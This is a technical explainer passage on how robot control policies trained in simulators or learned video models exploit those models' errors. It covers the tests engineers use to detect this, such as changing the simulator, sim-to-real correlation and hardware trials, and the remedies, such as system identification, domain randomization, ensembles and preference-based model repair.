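Such errors can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one way of approaching an object succeeds in 50% of real attempts, and the model wrongly predicts success for 5% of the failures. This approach then succeeds 52.5% of the time in the model. Another approach succeeds in 30% of real attempts, but from an angle at which the model wrongly predicts success for 60% of the failures. It succeeds 72% of the time in the model, so training shifts the policy toward it.

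False successes do the most damage when real ones are rare. If a policy's real success rate is 1% and the model turns 2% of the failures into successes, two-thirds of the rewarded rollouts are false. If the real success rate were 50%, only 2% of the rewarded rollouts would be false.

As Jiang and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, its success rate inside the video model kept rising, but its success rate in LIBERO itself increasingly lagged behind. The gap narrowed after they retrained the video model on rollouts from the improved policy. They trained the policy with a sampled-gradient method related to PPO and didn't differentiate through the video model.

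They also tested whether it matters which policy collects the data. The table shows average success rates on two of the four LIBERO task groups, for a policy that started with one demonstration per task.

| Data for the video model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training in a video model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 rollouts from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 rollouts from the original policy | 77.5% |
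| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5% |

Adding 1,000 rollouts from the original policy gained 1.7 points, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy gained 6.7. This supports the explanation that the harmful errors are in states that only the improved policy visits. Starting some imagined rollouts close to the decisive moment, such as just before a grasp, raised the success rate from 79.7% to 82.5%.

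Jiang and colleagues compared their full method, WoVR, with WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these safeguards. The LIBERO figures below are averages over all four task groups, again starting from one demonstration per task. The other rows show results for two real robot arms, each tested 30 times on each of three tasks.

| Test | Before training | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
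| LIBERO, all tasks | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 13.8% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| Franka Panda arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO didn't improve on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. Its gain on the AgileX arm was three more successes in 90 attempts, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute these weak results to hallucination, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because WMPO also used a different video model that generated less accurate images. The imperfect model limited the gains from training in these tests, but WMPO's average success rates didn't fall below those of the original policy.

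*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up for robots with several cameras and longer tasks, again warns that training the policy moves its actions away from the data used to train the model.

Training can also exploit errors in the network that judges success. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained the video model itself to earn high scores from existing video-rating networks. Some of its videos hid physical errors behind blur or shadows, simplified the background, or showed a robot that hardly moved. The rating networks scored these videos higher than they deserved. One with an obscured view got 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and one that broke the laws of physics got 3 out of 5 for physical realism.

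A robot policy's false success can come from either the video model or the classifier. If the video correctly shows the gripper missing its target and the classifier still gives a reward, a more accurate video model wouldn't help.

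## Testing a policy for exploitation before it is used

Engineers can often find out whether a policy relies on simulator errors by keeping the policy fixed and changing the simulator, so the first tests don't need a robot. They call the drop in performance from simulation to the real world the "reality gap". Aljalbout and colleagues call this drop the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the differences between the simulation and the real world.

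The table lists the main tests in rough order of cost.

| Test | Extra cost | Sign of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time step and tighter solver | Minutes of computing | The return drops or the motion changes |
| Different friction, mass and delay | Hundreds of rollouts | The return collapses after a small change |
| Second simulator | Hours or days to set up the robot | The policy falls or moves differently |
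| Predicted against actual return | Some rollouts in the actual system | The prediction is much too high |
| Ranking of several policies | Robot trials for every policy | The best policies in simulation do worse on the robot |
| Full hardware trials | Staff time and possible damage | Falls, drift or shaking |

### Changing the simulator

Halving the time step exposes policies that gain energy from numerical errors. In the earlier example of a weight that bounces on a spring ten times per second, cutting the step from 1 ms to 0.5 ms reduces the false growth in energy from about 50-fold to about 7-fold per second. A policy that moves by exploiting this error would slow down sharply. The policy has to keep choosing actions at the same rate, or the test would also change the controller. Running more solver iterations exposes policies that rely on contact forces the solver hadn't finished computing.

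Small changes in return may be noise. When Lu and Chen scored the same VMimic policy repeatedly, the results varied by up to 0.004 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeated scores of their PPO policies varied by up to 0.03.

The next test varies friction, mass and delay, first one at a time and then together. The training settings are a useful starting point. When training one G1 policy, *∇PO* (2026) varied the stiffness of the motor control by 20% in either direction, delayed actions by one step in half of the episodes, and pushed the robot. A test should go somewhat beyond the training range, since the policy has already been trained within it.

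Adding a delay is an especially useful test because a policy can score well in simulation by reacting too strongly. In the earlier system, which amplifies deviations by 1.1 per step, a policy that applies the correction −ks with k = 1.1 removes any deviation in a single step, the best possible result in simulation. If the correction arrives one step late, the deviation oscillates and grows by about 5% per step, or 11-fold in one second at 50 steps per second. With k = 0.3, the policy removes deviations more slowly but remains stable with the delay.

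A second simulator is most informative if it models contact differently. Lu and Chen trained policies in NablaEngine and scored them in MuJoCo Warp. The final policies averaged 0.930 in both, so they probably didn't exploit a bug in NablaEngine. But both programs compute the same MuJoCo physics, so the test can't show whether a policy exploits MuJoCo's assumptions about contact. When Aditya and colleagues switched to a simulator with a different contact model, they found that their humanoid depended on soft ground.

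### Comparing predictions with the actual system

If a policy was trained in a learned model, engineers can run it in the simulator that the model imitates and compare its returns in the two. This comparison exposed the failure of Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent. It is best to repeat the comparison during training, because a gap that widens as the predicted return rises suggests that the policy is exploiting the model.

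If the policy was trained in a hand-written simulator, engineers have to measure the actual return on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards often use information that a real robot can't measure, such as exact contacts. In that case, engineers have to compare something measurable instead, such as walking speed or joint error.

Replaying recorded actions helps to locate the error. Engineers record the robot's states and actions, run the same actions in the simulator, and calculate

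replay error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulated) − sₜ(real)‖²

over T steps. This needs no new robot trials if recordings already exist, but a long replay can be misleading. If the robot amplifies deviations by 1.1 per step, an initial difference of 1 mm grows to 12 cm after 50 steps, even in a perfect simulator. It is safer to replay many short segments, each starting from a recorded state.

Engineers also need to know whether a higher simulated return means a better robot. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores of several policies. Suppose we save four policies during one training run:

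| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The correlation is 1 for the early, middle and late policies, but −0.64 for all four. The simulator ranked the policies correctly until the final stage of training, when the policy probably began to exploit one of its errors. The late policy is therefore the better one to use. A high correlation among weak policies doesn't guarantee that the simulator will rank stronger ones correctly.

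Hardware trials should begin with slow motions and a safety strap. The number of trials limits what a success can prove. If a robot completes n independent trials without falling, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of falling is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% after 10 trials and 3% after 100.

### A walking policy that falls in a second simulator

Suppose a 30-kilogram four-legged robot learns to walk on ground that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 12,000 newtons per metre. It completes all 100 test rollouts in the training simulator, but falls in 90 of 100 in MuJoCo with stiff ground. These numbers are invented, but the failure follows the pattern that Schwarke and colleagues found with soft contact. An engineer could trace the cause as follows:

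1. **Check the transfer.** Hang the robot in the air in both simulators and send the same motor commands. The joints move alike, so the joint order, motor settings and leg masses probably match.
2. **Halve the time step.** The return in the training simulator changes by 1%, so integration errors aren't the main cause.
3. **Vary friction, mass and delay.** No single change causes more than 5 falls in 100.
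4. **Compare the contacts.** When the robot stands still, each foot carries about 74 newtons and sinks 6 mm into the training simulator's ground, but less than 1 mm in MuJoCo. When it moves in the training simulator, all four feet leave the ground together and sink 2.5 cm on landing. The robot is bouncing rather than walking.
5. **Change only the ground.** Doubling the stiffness in the training simulator causes 35 falls in 100, and doubling it again causes 80. Softening MuJoCo's ground to match the training simulator reduces the falls there from 90 to 4.

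Changing only the ground stiffness makes the robot fall in one simulator and prevents most falls in the other, so stiffness is the cause. Without this last comparison, the bouncing would have been only a plausible explanation.

Retraining with hard contact may not work. When Schwarke and colleagues combined hard contact with analytic gradients, their robot placed its feet in unreasonable positions and sometimes failed. Their sigmoid-smoothed contact is a better choice because its stiffness can increase during training without making the simulation unstable. Alternatively, the engineer can keep contact hard in the forward pass and soften it only in the backward pass.

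The new policy then has to go through all the tests again. If the engineer keeps adjusting the training until a policy passes in MuJoCo, a good score there means less because MuJoCo has become part of the selection process. The engineer should therefore save at least one test, such as a third simulator, for the end.

### System identification

System identification means adjusting the simulator's parameters until the simulated motion matches recordings of the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues report that it has repeatedly been crucial for transferring policies in navigation, walking and manipulation. Besides masses and friction, engineers often estimate the delay between a command and the motor's response.

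Different parameter values can fit the same recording. If a robot pushes a block across a table at constant speed, the force equals μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A block with twice the mass and half the friction coefficient needs the same force. But the heavier block is harder to accelerate, so the recordings should also include changes in speed.

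Tuning a simulator's parameters can't make up for something important missing from its equations. Many simulators assume that motors produce the commanded torque immediately, but real motors respond late and their gears have play in them. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained a neural network on data from the real ANYmal robot to predict how its motors respond, then used this network for all 12 joints in the simulation. The resulting controller beat the robot's speed record by 25%, though the record alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the motor model.

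Identification needs data from the actual machine, and the results become outdated as parts wear, temperatures change and batteries drain.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different friction, masses, delays or sensor noise. A policy that relies on one exact value earns a low average return. Aljalbout and colleagues say the method contributed to some of the most impressive transfers to real robots, including dexterous robot hands, walking quadrupeds and champion-level drone racing. These systems also used other techniques, so their success doesn't measure the effect of randomization alone.

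The main drawback of training a policy on a range of physical properties is over-caution. Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 3 metres per second and has to stop before a wall. With a friction coefficient of 1.0, it needs 0.46 metres, but with 0.4 it needs 1.15 metres. If the policy trains on the whole range and can't sense the friction, it has to start braking 1.15 metres from the wall on every surface. Some policies reduce this over-caution by estimating properties such as friction from the robot's recent motion and adapting to them.

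Randomization also can't remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. In the walking example, varying friction and mass during training would still have left the robot on soft ground in every rollout. Including much stiffer ground would expose the problem, but it could also make the analytic gradients explode.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Learned models need a different defence because their errors depend on where the training data lie. One such defence is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task with different starting weights or different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. ME-TRPO, an early ensemble method, trains the policy on rollouts from all the networks, so the policy gains little reward from exploiting an error in only one of them.

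Other methods use the disagreement to keep the policy away from uncertain states. According to Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, MOPO lowers the predicted return where the ensemble is uncertain, while MOReL stops a rollout once the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In simple form, MOPO replaces the reward r with

r − λu

where u is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty.

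Suppose the predicted reward per step is 1.0 for a familiar route, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 1.3 for an unfamiliar one, with an uncertainty of 0.4. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, so the policy takes the familiar route. This is the right choice if the prediction of 1.3 is far too high, but if the unfamiliar route really earns 1.25, the robot gets a fifth less reward than it could have.

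MOPO and MOReL were designed for training on a fixed dataset, where the robot can't return to an uncertain state to find out what happens. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that such methods give up much of the benefit of a model, which is that it can predict beyond its data. If all the networks in an ensemble smooth over the same collision, their predictions may also agree closely and still be wrong. Training five networks also takes about five times as much computation as training one.

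Short rollouts also keep the policy near recorded states, but they rely more on the critic, and the theoretical safe horizon supports them only under worst-case assumptions. Collecting fresh data with the current policy is better where possible. This helped WoVR much more than extra data from the original policy did, but it requires the robot to run policies that may still be exploiting the model.

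### Policy-aware simulator learning

Standard training makes a model accurate on average, but a policy can exploit a rare error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training the model to minimise its largest error in predicting any policy's return:

max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

As before, J is the real return of a policy π and Ĵ its predicted return.

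Finding the worst policy directly is difficult, so they turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A second policy, the explorer, acts in the actual system. Its reward at each step is the distance between the true distribution of next states and the one that the model predicts. If E is the highest discounted return that any explorer can earn, then for every policy

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γLE

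where L is the greatest rate at which the model's predicted return changes with the state. For example, if no explorer can find an average error above 1 cm per step and γ = 0.99, E is at most 1 metre. If L is 2 units of return per metre, the model can't misjudge any policy by more than about 2 units.

In practice, the true error is unknown, so another network estimates it by learning to distinguish real next states from predicted ones. The explorer collects data where the estimate is high, the program retrains the model on these data, and the cycle repeats.

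Dann and colleagues tested this on four small control tasks. Each method first collected one million steps of data in the actual environment. A new policy then trained entirely inside the learned model. With the policy-aware model, it came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. With a standard model, whose data came from a policy that sought high rewards, it failed on three. The actual environment was itself a simulation, so the experiment tested exploitation of a learned model but not transfer to a robot. The two methods also differed in both how they collected data and how they trained the model, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

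In another experiment, the method reduced prediction errors in difficult regions, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On a pendulum, however, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The standard model was trained only on the initial data, which contained few examples from the difficult regions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from collecting better data.

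On a robot that runs at 50 steps per second, one million steps would take about five and a half hours of continuous motion. The explorer would also seek out states that the model predicts badly, which for a walking robot probably include falls. Some of this effort could be wasted, since the explorer gets the same reward for finding an error whether or not it affects the task.

### Repairing a model from preferences

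People can often see that a predicted motion is impossible even if they couldn't demonstrate the correct one. RENEW uses such judgements to correct a learned model. It shows a person two predicted transitions and asks which is more realistic. If the model gives transition A a log-probability of ℓ(A), the method assumes that the person will choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

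Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that an agent passes through a wall and a 20% chance that it stops there. The formula predicts that a person will choose stopping only 25% of the time. When people consistently choose stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

The question has to be which motion is more realistic. A person asked which motion is better might choose the agent that goes through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and this would reinforce the error.

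RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by mainly querying states where an ensemble of three models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on small mazes with 1,600 labels. In a 10 by 10 maze, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while queries starting from random states raised it to 93.2%. On another puzzle, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while random queries made it worse.

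Preferences contain much less information than recorded data. Training a model from scratch took about one million preference labels to reach accuracy comparable to training on 1,000 recorded transitions. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about four and a half hours to provide 1,600 labels and nearly 2,800 hours to provide one million. The labels came from a program that knew the correct answer, so the results don't account for human mistakes. The experiments mainly measured prediction accuracy rather than the performance of policies trained in the repaired model.

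For robots, the method would probably catch a foot that passes through the floor, but not friction that is 10% too high. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to catch only obvious violations of physics.

### Quadrupeds and drones

Several four-legged robots have walked with policies trained by analytic gradients. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (Song, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2024) trained a policy for the Mini Cheetah, a small one. During training, the accurate but non-differentiable simulator IsaacGym computed the motion, and the gradients came from a much simpler model that treats the robot's body as a single rigid block. The policy therefore couldn't raise its return by exploiting the simple model's errors. The trained policy ran on the physical robot without further training.

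In simulation, the differentiable simulation method trained a walking policy with a single robot and 24,000 steps of data, while PPO failed under the same conditions. PPO improved much more than this method with more simulated robots. *Agile Robotics* (2024), which summarises this research, describes it as the first demonstration of differentiable simulation controlling a real quadruped.

Bagajo and colleagues, who include Schwarke, make the narrower claim that their ANYmal was the first real quadruped to walk after training exclusively in a differentiable simulator. Their simulator used Schwarke and colleagues' smoothed contact to compute the motion as well as the gradients, so it is a more demanding test of whether policies trained with smoothed contact can transfer to a real robot.

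*Open-DiffLoco* (2026) trained policies with SHAC in MJX, without reference motions to imitate. On a real quadruped, the policies followed speed commands in all directions and coped with uneven terrain and disturbances. Together with Kim and colleagues' trotting robot, these results show that policies trained with analytic gradients can transfer to real robots. But researchers usually publish the policies that worked, so the results don't show how often such policies fail.

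Aljalbout and colleagues describe drone policies that were trained in simulation and have beaten human champions at racing. These policies learned by sampling, so their success provides little evidence about analytic gradients. It does show that a flight simulator can be accurate enough for very fast manoeuvres after careful system identification and randomization. Simulators rarely model air turbulence or the drop in power as batteries drain, and a policy trained with analytic gradients would still have to cope with both.

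### The Unitree G1

Lu and Chen ran two VMimic policies on a physical G1. One scored 0.867 in simulation after 9.8 minutes of training, and the other scored 0.911 after 3 hours. Both came from versions of the method earlier than the one that reached 0.929. Neither needed real-world data, system identification or further training.

Both policies performed the same seven trials, which covered a walk, three dances and a fighting sequence, and neither fell. A team member held a slack safety strap. With the policy trained for 3 hours, the joint angles had a root-mean-square error of 3.9 degrees relative to the reference motion.

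Fourteen trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 19%, even if we treat the two policies as one and the trials as independent. The trials used only 5 of the 40 training clips, and each lasted 9 to 35 seconds, while the average clip lasts 3.7 minutes. Joint error also doesn't measure how far the robot drifts across the floor. Lu and Chen list systematic hardware tests as future work. Aditya and colleagues' hardware test of Bundled Contact Gradients was similarly small.

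*QTOP* (2026) ran a larger test on the same robot, comparing a new training method with PPO on 32 motions, three times each, for 96 trials per method. The PPO policy took extra steps to keep its balance during fast arm movements and drifted from the reference. Counting falls would not have revealed this weakness. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes harsher tests, in which people pushed and dragged a G1 and placed it on a soft mattress, which it had never encountered in training. On the mattress, the robot could still crouch with both feet down, but it would have needed dedicated training to walk stably.
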